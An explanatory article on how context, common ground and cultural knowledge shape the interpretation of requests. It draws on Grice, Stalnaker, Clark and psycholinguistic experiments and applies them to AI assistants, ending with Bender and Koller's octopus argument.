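# How AI systems use context and culture to interpret what users mean

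## What speakers leave unsaid and listeners fill in

Interpreting a request means working out what someone wants from words that state only part of it. Human listeners fill in the rest from the situation, earlier conversation and the habits of their communities, usually without noticing. An AI assistant has to reach a similar result, often with much less information. Most of the terms used to describe this problem come from pragmatics, the field of linguistics and philosophy that studies what people mean by their words on a particular occasion.

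The request "Remind me on 03/04" doesn't fix the date, even for someone who understands every word. A reader in London or Delhi will usually put the day first and read it as 3 April, while a reader in Chicago will put the month first and read it as 4 March. Both readings are valid because each follows a convention, a regular way of using words or forms within a community, and the digits don't show which convention the writer had in mind. The request also leaves out the year, the hour and the thing to remember.

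A colleague at the next desk might still work out what the writer means. She knows that 4 March has passed, and she heard him grumbling about a tax form ten minutes ago. The situational context of a request includes its time, place, participants, visible surroundings, earlier talk and purpose, and she knows most of these. She may also know that he grew up in Ohio.

### Kinds of gap

Some gaps come from words with more than one meaning. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, cite a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Both senses of "meet" belong to the same English, but a word's senses can also belong to different communities. In the *Common ground* chapter of *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) notes that biscuits can be sweet or savoury in Britain but are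 always savoury in America, and that a botanist counts the ripened ovary of any seed-bearing plant as fruit, edible or not. He concludes that nobody can state a word's conventional meaning without saying which community it holds for.

Listeners need context to work out who or what a pronoun refers to, and which place and time "here" and "now" mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice." Someone who knows English but not the context can tell only that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, the listener must also find out who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, and which meaning of "vice" the speaker intended.

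Speakers also omit details. In Clark's example, a speaker can say "She's going outside" to tell a friend that Elizabeth is leaving her house at that moment, without naming Elizabeth or the house. "Book a table for Friday" omits the restaurant, the hour and the number of guests. Cultural references omit background knowledge. A shopper who says the supermarket "was like Black Friday" relies on the listener having heard of the sales and the crowds, which a dictionary definition of "black" doesn't explain.

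Listeners have to set aside the literal meaning of an idiom. When Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, he takes the phrase literally and replies that he is very ticklish. Indirect requests require a similar step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", to which people seldom answer "Yes"; they close the door. The question is a simple case of implicature, Grice's term for something that a speaker conveys without saying and that the listener must infer.

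A single request can contain several of these gaps. "Can you get us in somewhere near here after the match?" has the form of a question about ability, and "get us in" is an idiom for making a booking. The listener has to know who "us" refers to, where "here" is, and which match the speaker means. The speaker has also left out the price and the kind of food. Friends regularly talk to each other this way without trouble.

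### Common ground

Speakers can leave things unsaid because they have some idea of what the listener will fill in. For this to work, the two must share the relevant knowledge and also know that they share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead addresses one email to both of them, her visit becomes common ground. Only then can Fred say to Barney, "Shall we take her to lunch?" and count on Barney to know whom he means.

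Common ground is what the people in a conversation all know, believe or assume, and take each other to know, believe or assume. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. He chooses "accept" over "believe" because people often let a falsehood stand for convenience. At a party, Alice may refer to "the man drinking a martini" when Bob knows that the man has Perrier in his glass. Bob goes along with the description because he knows whom she means and the drink doesn't matter to the conversation.

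The "and so on" bothers Clark. Nobody holds an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and cutting the series short hardly helps: at the fourth level two people already need 16 separate propositions, and a third person raises that to 81. He prefers a definition from the philosopher David Lewis, which starts from the evidence. Some proposition is common ground for a community when there is a basis, such as an event or a scene, that meets three conditions:

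1. Every member has the information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to every member that every member has this information.
3. The basis indicates the proposition to every member.

Clark's own example is a conch shell that he and his son examine together on a beach. The same idea applies to two clerks in a Chicago office who fill in forms that print the month before the day. Each clerk can see the forms and see the other using them, and the forms show which order to use. When one writes "03/04" to the other, both can take it to mean March 4 without working through a chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

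Scholars still disagree sharply about whether common ground must involve an infinite structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lewis's version is more useful for interpreting requests because it focuses on the evidence two people share, which can be investigated.

Stalnaker also gave the field a way to picture what an utterance does. Common ground is a set of propositions; the context set is the set of possibilities compatible with them, the ways the world might be that are still open in the conversation. (Stephenson (2009), in lecture notes for a course at MIT, remarks that people mix the two terms up a lot.) Suppose that Betty and Barney, at breakfast, have three possibilities open for the day:

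- it rains;
- it stays dry but is too cold for swimming;
- it stays dry and is warm enough for swimming.

They agree that it will not rain, which leaves two possibilities. Betty then reads a forecast of 24°C and tells Barney that it will be warm enough to swim. If he accepts this, one possibility remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, a supplement to its entry on assertion, the content of an accepted assertion joins the common ground, and the speakers presuppose it from then on. Barney can then ask "Shall I bring the towels?" without mentioning water.

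The context-set model has limits, and one of them affects requests. If Barney's promise to mow the lawn only rules out possibilities in which the lawn stays long, it looks the same as a prediction. Commands raise the same problem. The linguist Paul Portner's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and considers ad hoc, is to add a separate to-do list that commands change. "Remind me on 03/04" then adds an item to someone's list, and the context set still helps determine what that item is.

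People can be wrong about their common ground, because each acts on an individual belief about it. Stalnaker calls a context defective when any participant's belief about the common ground is wrong. Some defects are obvious at once, as when Alice looks at the baby girl in Bob's arms and asks "How old is he?", and Bob can correct her. Others may go unnoticed. Suppose a writer in Chicago asks an assistant in London for a reminder on "03/04", meaning 4 March, and the assistant reads it as 3 April. Each assumes the other uses the same date format, so the error surfaces only when no reminder comes on 4 March. If the writer had typed "04/25" for 25 April, the assistant would have asked about it, because there is no twenty-fifth month.

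### Communities and acquaintances

Clark divides common ground by where the evidence for it comes from. People share communal common ground because they belong to the same community, such as a nation, a city, a profession, a religion or the followers of a sport. They share personal common ground because they have talked or experienced something together. Clark compares the memory behind communal common ground to an encyclopedia with a chapter for each community, and the memory behind personal common ground to a diary.

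People who belong to the same community can treat what its members know as communal common ground. They show membership in many ways, including accent, dress, jargon, standing behind a shop counter, or saying where they come from. How much two people can assume they share depends on whether both are insiders. Clark imagines meeting Ann, a New Zealander and an eye specialist, when he is neither. He can assume she knows the name of her prime minister and the price of petrol at home, but he doesn't know these things himself, so she can't talk as if he did. If it turns out that both love classical music, they can immediately assume a great deal of shared knowledge, from who the Bachs were to what a bassoon looks like. Similarly, an outsider can know that New Zealanders must have some settled way of writing dates without knowing which one it is.

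Smaller communities also exist within larger ones. A San Franciscan can assume that a visitor from Los Angeles knows what Californians generally know, but not the names of San Francisco's streets.

Evidence creates common ground only when it is open to both people. Sherlock Holmes may recognise a shoemaker by the calluses on his thumb, but unless the shoemaker realises this, the two cannot yet take his trade for granted in conversation. The evidence can also mislead. Clark has heard many people with non-local accents complain that locals give them directions suited to a stranger, however long they have lived in a place.

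Personal common ground rests on two further kinds of evidence. One is shared surroundings, as when two people look at the same shell or hear the same scream from the next room, and each can see that the other has noticed. The other is joint action, especially earlier conversation. Once a speaker has told a friend about Elizabeth, the speaker can refer to her as "she". Shared history also lets couples use private phrases. One couple in a study that Clark cites said "jelly beans" to mean "You're talking over my head", which an outsider could not have guessed from knowing their country or class.

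The two kinds of common ground work together, and the communal kind usually supports the other. A visitor who points at a painting and says "That is by Picasso" relies on both people being able to see it, but the remark works only if both already know that Picasso was a painter.

### Working out an implicature

Common ground alone does not explain how a listener gets from "There is a garage round the corner" to the belief that the garage is open. Grice's explanation begins with what he called the cooperative principle, that speakers should contribute what the conversation requires at that stage, given its accepted purpose or direction. He sorted more specific expectations into four groups of maxims: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs), Quality (do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly).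 He stated them as if the purpose were to exchange information, but added that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do.

In his example, A stands beside a car that will not move and says that he is out of petrol. B replies that there is a garage round the corner. A can reason as follows:

1. B has said only that a garage exists nearby.
2. A has no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating, so the remark should bear on A's need for petrol.
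3. It bears on that need only if B thinks that the garage is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell.
4. B knows that A can work this out, and has done nothing to stop him.
5. B therefore conveys that the garage is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol.

Grice accepts that people may grasp the implicature at once, without reasoning through these steps, but he requires that an argument of this sort could replace the intuition. The argument needs the conventional meaning of the words, the identity of whatever they refer to, the principle and its maxims, the context and some background knowledge. It also needs both parties to have all this available, and to know or assume that they both do. This last requirement is common ground, and a listener from elsewhere can fail to meet it. To an American, a garage is a place to park or repair a car, so he lacks the background knowledge needed for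 the third step.

A speaker can cancel an implicature. Someone who tells a driver without petrol that there is a garage round the corner implies that it is open, yet he can add "but I think it shuts at six" without contradicting himself. An implicature can also be indefinite. In another of Grice's examples, B says of a friend with a new job in a bank that he "hasn't been to prison yet". B may mean that the friend gives in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice holds that if several such explanations would make the remark cooperative, the speaker has implied the loose set of them. So a listener who reasons perfectly may still be unable to settle on one reading, because the remark itself is indefinite.

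### How people check that they have understood

Grice and Stalnaker mostly describe what a listener can infer alone. Clark and Brennan describe how speakers and listeners work together to establish that something said has been understood well enough for their purpose. They call this process grounding. The fuller name, conversational grounding, distinguishes it from other uses of the word.

Clark and Brennan's first example comes from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling a little on the last word. She asks, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she says no. Clark and Brennan hold that Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he finished the sentence. A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives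 evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete only when both believe the utterance has been understood. Barbara's query, Alan's "yeah" and the start of her answer all belong to the acceptance phase.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it unless they hear a complaint. This evidence commonly takes three forms: listeners say "uh huh" or nod, they take a relevant next turn, such as answering a question, or they keep paying attention without looking puzzled or turning away. A relevant next turn also keeps the process from going on forever, because it shows understanding and moves the conversation forward at the same time. An answer that doesn't fit reveals a misunderstanding just as quickly. When Chico says that he is ticklish, Miss Dimple knows to try again. Any move that serves this process, such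 as a clarifying question, an acknowledgement or a repair, is called a grounding act.

Under the grounding criterion, both parties must believe that the listener has understood to a degree "sufficient for current purposes", so the amount of evidence they need depends on the purpose. In a study that Clark and Brennan report, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the call useless. Few people check gossip that carefully. By the same standard, an assistant can accept a vague date for a reminder to water the plants, but it should confirm the date for a reminder about a visa appointment.

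According to Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, people in a conversation also try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A rough phrase and a quick correction can take the pair less work than a perfect phrase would take the speaker. This explains why speakers say "what's his name" and wait for help. An older principle, that speakers should spend as little effort as will let their listeners understand easily, implies instead that a good speaker produces a finished sentence the first time. Under Clark and Brennan's principle, it is sensible to write "03/04" to someone who can look up and ask "March?"

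How much effort speakers save by leaving things unsaid depends on the medium. Saying "okay" face to face takes almost no effort. When typed, it is hard to time and may interrupt the other person, so people give fewer such signals and try to do more within each turn. A typed request to an assistant therefore arrives without the nods and puzzled looks that show a speaker whether a short phrase was understood.

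### Three uses of "grounding", and what a language model receives

Writers on AI use "grounding" in two other senses. One is connecting words to the world, as when a robot links the word "cup" to an object that its camera picks up. The other is tying a model's answer to retrieved documents, as when a company's help system finds the holiday policy and answers only from it. A system that succeeds in one sense can still fail in another. The help system may reproduce the policy word for word and still give an employee in Dublin the rules for the Boston office, because nothing in the exchange established which office she meant. That is a failure of conversational grounding, which is what "grounding" means from here on unless qualified.

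Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It produces an answer by making such predictions one after another. Developers usually train it further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input includes the user's message, normally the earlier messages in the conversation, and any instructions from the developer. It may also include documents or today's date, and many models accept images or sound. The model has no other information about the situation, so anything missing from the input must be filled in from patterns it learned in training, or stay missing. For example, one product may send "Remind me on 03/04" with the phone's region setting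 and the current date, while another sends only the text.

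## How people use shared knowledge to find the meaning

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how shared knowledge helps listeners understand, mostly by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Their early experiments were about general knowledge, such as what happens at a wedding. Later, they tested whether listeners keep track of which knowledge the speaker shares, and they still disagree about whether listeners do.

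### What background knowledge does

In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, Bransford and Johnson (1972) played 52 people a recorded passage about a procedure. The first step is to "arrange items into different groups", and there is a warning against doing too much at once. The words are common and the grammar simple, but the passage makes little sense until the listener learns that it is about washing clothes.

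Eighteen of the listeners learned the topic before hearing the passage, 17 learned it only afterwards and 17 never learned it. Those who knew it beforehand recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for those who never learned it and 2.7 for those who learned it afterwards. The groups' average ratings of their own understanding, on a seven-point scale, were 4.5, 2.3 and 2.1 respectively. Presumably all the listeners knew how to do laundry, but most didn't know while listening that the passage was about it, and finding out afterwards didn't help.

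Bransford and Johnson's other passage describes a man serenading a woman in a tall building through a loudspeaker that hangs from balloons. People who first saw a drawing of the scene recalled an average of 8.0 of the 14 ideas, while four other groups averaged between 3.6 and 4.0. One of those groups had seen a drawing of the same objects in a different arrangement, so knowing which objects the passage referred to wasn't enough. Both passages are artificial, and ordinary speech rarely leaves out so much.

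*A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, Joag-Dev and Anderson, 1979) describes a study in which Indian and American adults read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding, and wrote down each from memory. Both groups read the letter from their own culture faster and remembered more of it. They also added details that weren't in it but suited the occasion. When recalling the other letter, they made more errors that changed its meaning. For example, the American bride wore her grandmother's dress, which followed the custom of wearing something old and something borrowed, but one Indian reader remembered the dress as too old and out of fashion.

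Both groups read both letters, and each letter was easier for one of the groups, so the difficulty of the text can't explain the result. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) point out in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* that earlier studies usually gave readers one familiar story and one foreign story, and the foreign one may have been harder.

Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, reexamined the same recalls to see how readers handled words such as "because" and "since". In the American letter, the men were in surprisingly good shape because they had been at a stag party until 3 a.m. Eight Indian readers recalled the party but left out the remark about the men's shape, which the party was meant to explain. The results for the Indian letter were less clear, partly because readers confused two neighbouring sentences.

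She also asked an Indian woman and an American woman to read the Indian letter and comment on each clause. One sentence says that the groom's parents caused no trouble "even though Prema's husband is their only son". The Indian reader explained that parents with one son can make heavy demands, so their restraint was worth mentioning. The American reader guessed that the groom had married someone of lower social status.

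Earlier in the letter, the writer states that "the marriage was arranged only a month ago". The American saw at once that this could mean either that the families had chosen the match or that someone had organised the event. The Indian reader took an arranged marriage so much for granted that she mentioned it only when Steffensen asked directly. "I didn't even think of it any other way," she said. Two readers can't establish a general rule, but the case suggests that insiders seldom warn outsiders about an ambiguity because they may not notice it.

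Speech gives similar results. In *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language* (Steffensen and Colker, 1982), 15 Aboriginal women in Australia's Northern Territory and 15 American women in Illinois listened to two stories about illness. In one, a boy falls ill from spoiled food, and in the other, the spirit of a sacred site puts bones into a man's body. Each group again remembered more of its own story and distorted more of the other. But the two groups were not equally disadvantaged. The Aboriginal women had some experience of Western medicine despite not belonging to a Western community, while the Americans knew nothing of Aboriginal medicine. Across both groups, the women recalled an average of 20.3 ideas from the Western story and 16.1 from the Aboriginal one.

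Communities within one country also differ, though less sharply. Reynolds and his colleagues gave 186 eighth-grade pupils in Illinois a letter about an exchange of insults in a school lunch queue. It described "sounding", also called "the dozens", a contest of ritual insults played mainly by Black teenagers. Black pupils more often read the episode as verbal play, and white pupils more often read it as a fight. In a summary that Steffensen quotes, a white pupil changed "the dozens were flying" to fists flying by the dozens. Yet many Black pupils also read the episode as a fight, and all the groups rated statements about a fight as more likely to match the letter. Knowing a pupil's community would have helped someone guess how the pupil read the letter, but the guess would often have been wrong.

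### Whom "this man" picks out

A reader can use anything she knows, whether or not the writer knows she knows it. According to theories of common ground, however, listeners in a conversation favour knowledge that they and the speaker share and know they share. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) tested this in *Common Ground and the Understanding of Demonstrative Reference*, using phrases that could each refer to several things.

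In one experiment, people saw a picture of several kinds of flowers and were asked for the colour of "this flower". When one kind stood out, most people named its colour without hesitation. When none did, people tended to ask which flower the questioner meant. This fits the idea that listeners choose what is obvious to both parties, but it also fits the simpler idea that they choose what is obvious to themselves.

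To separate the two, the experimenters used a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, with his budget director, David Stockman. They asked some people "You know who this man is, don't you?" and others "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" The first question led far more people to answer about Reagan, and the second led more to answer about Stockman. Both groups saw the same photograph, so one face being more noticeable can't explain the difference. A listener could reason that a speaker who expects her to know the man must mean the president, and that a speaker who doubts it must mean Stockman.

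The psychologist Boaz Keysar thinks this conclusion goes too far. *Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) argues that when two people mutually know something, each of them also knows it individually. A listener who uses a shared fact may therefore be using it because it is shared or merely because she knows it. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, so Keysar says researchers should prefer it until an experiment rules it out. The people who heard the questions about the photograph were themselves more familiar with Reagan than with Stockman, and that alone could have produced their answers.

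His remedy is to keep the information the same and change only whether the two people share it. Researchers could repeat the photograph test with one questioner from the listener's own community and another from outside it. The laundry passage and the wedding letters don't meet his standard either, because they compare people who have some knowledge, or know that it applies, with people who don't. They show that knowledge helps, but not whether a listener also benefits from knowing that it is shared.

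Keysar accepts that people probably use common ground in some form, and he names several experiments that meet the standard. In one, by Gerrig and Littman, Yale students imagined someone telling them "That game was a disaster" after a football game between Yale and Brown. They were more confident of the meaning when the speaker was a friend rather than a stranger. The students knew the same amount about the game in both cases, so the difference must come from what they could assume about the speaker.

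### Partners and overhearers

Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, studied how people work out which communities their conversation partner belongs to when no one tells them at the start. Over several rounds, one partner described pictures of New York landmarks so that the other could put a matching set in the same order. In some pairs both people knew the city, in some neither did, and in others only one did.

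Partners recognised each other's level of knowledge almost at once, generally without asking. Suppose a New Yorker says "the Citicorp Building" and her partner asks whether that's the one with the slanted top. His question identifies the picture and suggests that he doesn't know the building by name, so she can describe the next few landmarks by their appearance. People who knew the city supplied names, newcomers learned them, and the descriptions became more efficient. Keysar considers this a sound test because a New Yorker's own knowledge stays the same whoever she talks to. It is better evidence of how speakers choose words than of how listeners interpret them, and naming landmarks makes differences in knowledge unusually easy to spot.

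Taking part in a conversation helps listeners understand the speaker, beyond the help they get from shared background knowledge. Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, had one person tell another how to arrange 12 odd geometric figures while a third person listened and tried to arrange them too. All three began as strangers with the same background information. The overhearer heard every word but arranged the figures less accurately than the person being addressed. Overhearers who came in after the first two rounds did even worse.

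Clark and Brennan's account of conversational grounding explains the gap. A speaker and her partner refine a description until both are satisfied, then move on. The overhearer may have needed one more detail, but he can't ask for it. If the partner sees a figure as a skater and the overhearer sees a bird, the pair can keep calling it "the skater", but the overhearer has to guess which figure they mean. Abstract figures make this problem worse because people can see them in so many ways. The overhearer would probably have had less trouble with twelve ordinary household objects.

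### The candle the speaker couldn't see

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tested listeners directly by placing two people on opposite sides of an upright grid of open boxes. A director told the listener which objects to move. Some boxes were closed on the director's side, so the listener could see objects that the director couldn't, and the listener knew this.

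A listener sees three candles of different sizes, but the smallest is hidden from the director. When the director asks for "the small candle", she must mean the middle-sized one. Eye tracking showed that listeners often looked first at the smallest candle, and they were slower to settle on the right one than when the hidden object was unrelated. Sometimes they reached for the hidden candle.

Keysar and his colleagues concluded that listeners start from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct mistakes. This makes practical sense because two people in the same room can usually see most of the same things, so an interpretation based on the listener's own view is quick and generally right. Checking what the speaker knows takes effort, which listeners can save for when something seems wrong.

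In a later experiment, reported in *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), participants hid an object in a paper bag and knew that the director had no idea what it was. A participant might hide a roll of tape while a cassette tape stood where both people could see it. When the director asked for "the tape", many participants reached for the bag. In four such trials, 71 per cent tried to move the bag at least once, and 46 per cent did so in at least half of the trials. Not knowing what the director knew is therefore a poor explanation for their mistakes. Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) later found that people made more of these errors when they had less working memory to spare, as one would expect if correcting for the speaker's perspective takes effort.

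### Common ground as one cue among several

Other psychologists objected that the hidden object fitted the speaker's words better than the intended one did. In the candle test, the speaker used the word "small", and the hidden candle was the smallest one the listener could see. Even a listener who considered common ground from the start might therefore look at it.

Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The Effects of Common Ground and Perspective on Domains of Referential Interpretation*, removed this advantage by using identical shapes. A listener might have two red triangles, one that both people knew about and one that only the listener knew about. From the earliest measurable moments, listeners looked more at the shared triangle, though the private one still distracted them somewhat. Nadig and Sedivy (2002) found an early preference for shared objects even in children of five and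 six.

The wording also changes which objects are relevant. Brown-Schmidt, Gunlogson and Tanenhaus (2008) found that listeners who heard a question tended to look at objects only they could see, because people normally ask about things they don't know. A listener who ignored private information would do badly at answering questions.

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-Taking Behavior as the Probabilistic Weighing of Multiple Domains*, proposed that listeners consider both points of view at once and give each a weight. In simplified form:

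P(object | phrase) = w × P_shared(object | phrase) + (1 − w) × P_own(object | phrase)

The first term on the right is the probability that the speaker means an object, judged only from what both people can see. The second is the same probability judged from everything the listener can see. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the listener relies on the shared view.

This could account for both sets of results. In an example with invented numbers, a listener gives the shared view a weight of 0.4 and her own view a weight of 0.6. On the shared view, "the small candle" certainly means the middle-sized one. On her own view, it means the hidden candle with probability 0.9 and the middle-sized one with probability 0.1. Combining the two gives 0.54 for the hidden candle and 0.46 for the right one, so she tends to choose wrongly and seems self-centred. With two identical red triangles,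 her own view gives each 0.5, and the combined figures are 0.7 for the shared triangle and 0.3 for the private one, so the same listener seems considerate.

Barr (2008) found that listeners expected a speaker to mention shared objects before they heard the noun. Once they heard it, though, a private object with a similar-sounding name distracted them as much as a shared one did. He concluded that people use common ground to anticipate what a speaker will talk about, but not in the first stage of processing the word. Rubio-Fernández (2017) questioned whether the grid tests measure thinking about other minds at all, since participants can do well just by learning to ignore the closed boxes.

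The two sides agree on more than they did in 1997. Both now accept that listeners can use common ground early and that their private knowledge still interferes. They still disagree about whether listeners combine the two kinds of information from the first fraction of a second or use one to correct the other soon afterwards. This timing matters less to the speaker than whether the listener finally chooses the right object.

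### Chinese and American listeners

Wu and Keysar (2007), in *The Effect of Culture on Perspective Taking*, tested whether the errors depend on where people grew up. They gave the grid task to American students and to Chinese students who had recently come to the United States, each in their native language. Sixty-five per cent of the Americans moved a hidden object or asked which object the director meant at least once, compared with one Chinese participant (5 per cent). The Chinese students also spent less time looking at the hidden objects. Wu and Keysar suggested that people from a more interdependent culture pay more attention to others' points of view.

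Each group had only about 20 people, and the students all came from one American university. Wu, Barr and colleagues (2013) then examined the timing of the eye movements more closely. At first, the Chinese participants were as distracted as the Americans by what only they could see. But they recovered sooner and more completely, and the difference emerged between 600 and 1,400 milliseconds after the distraction began. This fits a cultural difference in how people correct their first interpretation better than a difference in the first interpretation itself.

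A later study, *Perspective-Taking Across Cultures* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019), found no such difference. It tested 62 Taiwanese and British adults in their own languages at their own universities. The two groups showed similar interference from their own point of view, and similar interference from the other person's. The tasks and populations differed from those in the 2007 study, so this doesn't prove the earlier finding wrong. But it is a good reason not to treat "Chinese listeners take the speaker's perspective and Americans don't" as an established fact, or to assume that every user from one country listens in the same way.

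### I know that you know that I know

To use common ground, listeners need a way to decide what belongs to it. *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses a story about a cinema called the Roxy to show why this is difficult.

Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night, and they talk about it. Later Bob sees in the late edition that the film is *Monkey Business*, and he circles the correction in red. Ann then finds the paper and recognises his circle, so she knows the correct film and knows that Bob knows it too. Bob doesn't know that she has seen the correction.

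Even so, she can't safely ask him whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Bob thinks that she still believes the early edition, so he will take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Ann needs Bob to know that she knows about the correction. The story can be extended to create the same kind of problem at the next level, and then at the one after that. If people had to check every level, they would never finish, yet they understand phrases like this within a second or so.

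Clark and Marshall propose that people look for one piece of evidence, from shared surroundings, earlier talk or membership of the same community, and add a few everyday assumptions instead of checking the levels. In Keysar's example, two people are stuck in traffic on a Chicago motorway and one says "this is a parking lot". They assume that both are paying attention and will draw the obvious conclusions. If the other replies that at least the parking is free, they assume that each understood the first remark. Two Chicagoans who joke that the Kennedy Expressway doesn't deserve its name assume that both belong to the city and that everyone there knows about its traffic.

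The philosopher Gilbert Harman showed that the conclusion itself can be finite. Ann and Bob mutually know a fact if they both know the fact and both know that this whole condition holds. The condition refers to itself, so it covers every level without listing them. Like David Lewis's definition, it makes mutual knowledge something a person could have in her head, though Harman's version doesn't explain how she would acquire it.

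Each kind of evidence can fail when an assumption behind it is false. One person may have been looking at his phone when the other pointed at the car in front, and a man who lives in Chicago may never drive. In Clark and Marshall's story, Bob's conclusion about the early edition was correct in the morning but out of date by the afternoon, and he had no way to know it. People accept this risk because a short exchange usually clears up the misunderstanding.

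### What a system would need

A system that interprets speech needs knowledge of the events and habits people talk about, and a way to tell which part of that knowledge applies. The people who heard the laundry passage without its topic knew how to wash clothes, but they couldn't tell that this knowledge applied. A system might similarly know a lot about Indian and American weddings and still misread "the marriage was arranged" unless something in the request or situation points to the right country. The school-lunch experiment suggests that a system should not rely too heavily on clues about country, since members of one community often read the same letter differently.

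The system also has to separate what it can see from what the user can see. Suppose a user looks at two versions of a report on her screen and says "open the older one". The system's file list includes a third version, an automatic backup older than both. If the system opens the oldest file in its list, she gets a file she doesn't know exists. But it shouldn't disregard the backup altogether, because she may next ask "Is there anything from before Monday?", and then she would need the backup.

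To make that distinction, a system needs some record of whether it treats a fact as shared because the user said it, because both could see it, or because people in her community generally know it. The reason matters when circumstances change. If a meeting moves after the user last looked at her calendar, "the three o'clock meeting" may still refer to the one she remembers. A system that keeps only the new time can't work out what she means. Ann would have a similar problem if she forgot which edition Bob thought she had read.

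Some of the necessary information emerges only during the conversation. A newcomer's question about a slanted roof changed how a New Yorker described the next picture, and a system would also have to adjust after a single reply. A program that summarises a recorded meeting is at a disadvantage because it only overhears the conversation. It may have every word and still be unable to identify which proposal "the second one" was, and there is no chance to clarify because the meeting is over.

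A machine needn't do all this in the same order as people, or make the same mistakes. In the paper-bag experiment, nearly half of the participants reached, in at least half of the trials, for an object that the director couldn't have meant. When a system is judged against people, it is worth first finding out how often people understand one another.

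## Whether a language model can have common ground with its user

A company that wants its assistant to "share the user's culture" could mean that the assistant should belong to the user's community, know the community's conventions, or only behave as if it knew them. A designer would have to do different work for each goal.

### Belonging, knowing and behaving

Acceptable behavior is the easiest goal to specify. A programmer can write a rule that treats "03/04" as 4 March whenever the phone's region setting is the United States, and can check it with only a list of requests and the answers that people in Chicago would accept. The rule fails when a Chicago user types "My London landlord's email says the rent is due 03/04, remind me". The landlord probably means 3 April, so the reminder comes a month early.

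A system that knows the convention can handle that request, because it can combine the American date format with other facts, such as who wrote the date. The designer has to give it material that shows who uses each format and when, then test it on requests that nobody wrote a rule for. The system can know a convention without belonging to the group that uses it, just as a travel agent in Delhi who books flights for American clients can read their dates correctly without being American.

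Membership in a community is harder to establish. Communal common ground, as Clark describes it, depends on people taking each other to be members of the same community. A designer can't create it just by adding text about Chicago, because users would also have to accept the system as a Chicagoan, and few would. Some philosophers of language use a less demanding idea of membership, on which a person can join a community of speakers by picking up a word from them. Neither kind of membership guarantees knowledge, since many native English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech.

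For most requests, a designer should therefore aim for a system that knows the conventions, though testers can observe only its behavior. Some critics doubt that a system can gain this knowledge by learning from text.

### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case that text alone isn't enough for natural language understanding (NLU). Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable between them. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the castaways. Its replies may be convincing for a while, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when the other castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered the things the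 words stand for.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning links words to something outside language, and in particular to what a speaker intends to convey.
2. A model that learns from text alone receives only words and the patterns among them, which Bender and Koller call form.
3. Form alone contains no information about what the words are linked to.
4. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

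Bender and Koller support the third premise with a programming example. Suppose a system has read any amount of Java code but has never seen what a program does when it runs. It would have no basis for running one itself. Similarly, a system that has learned from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos can't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but use them to show what the training data leave out.

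Bender and Koller's well-known argument does not cover every language model. Real collections of code include tests that state what a program should output for a given input, and Bender and Koller accept that a learner that recognised those tests could learn some meaning from them. They say the same of text paired with photographs or with records of how people reacted. In a later blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have become more multimodal since 2023 and more often work inside systems that use tools. The second premise of Bender and Koller's argument doesn't describe an assistant that has learned from images and from people's ratings of its answers.

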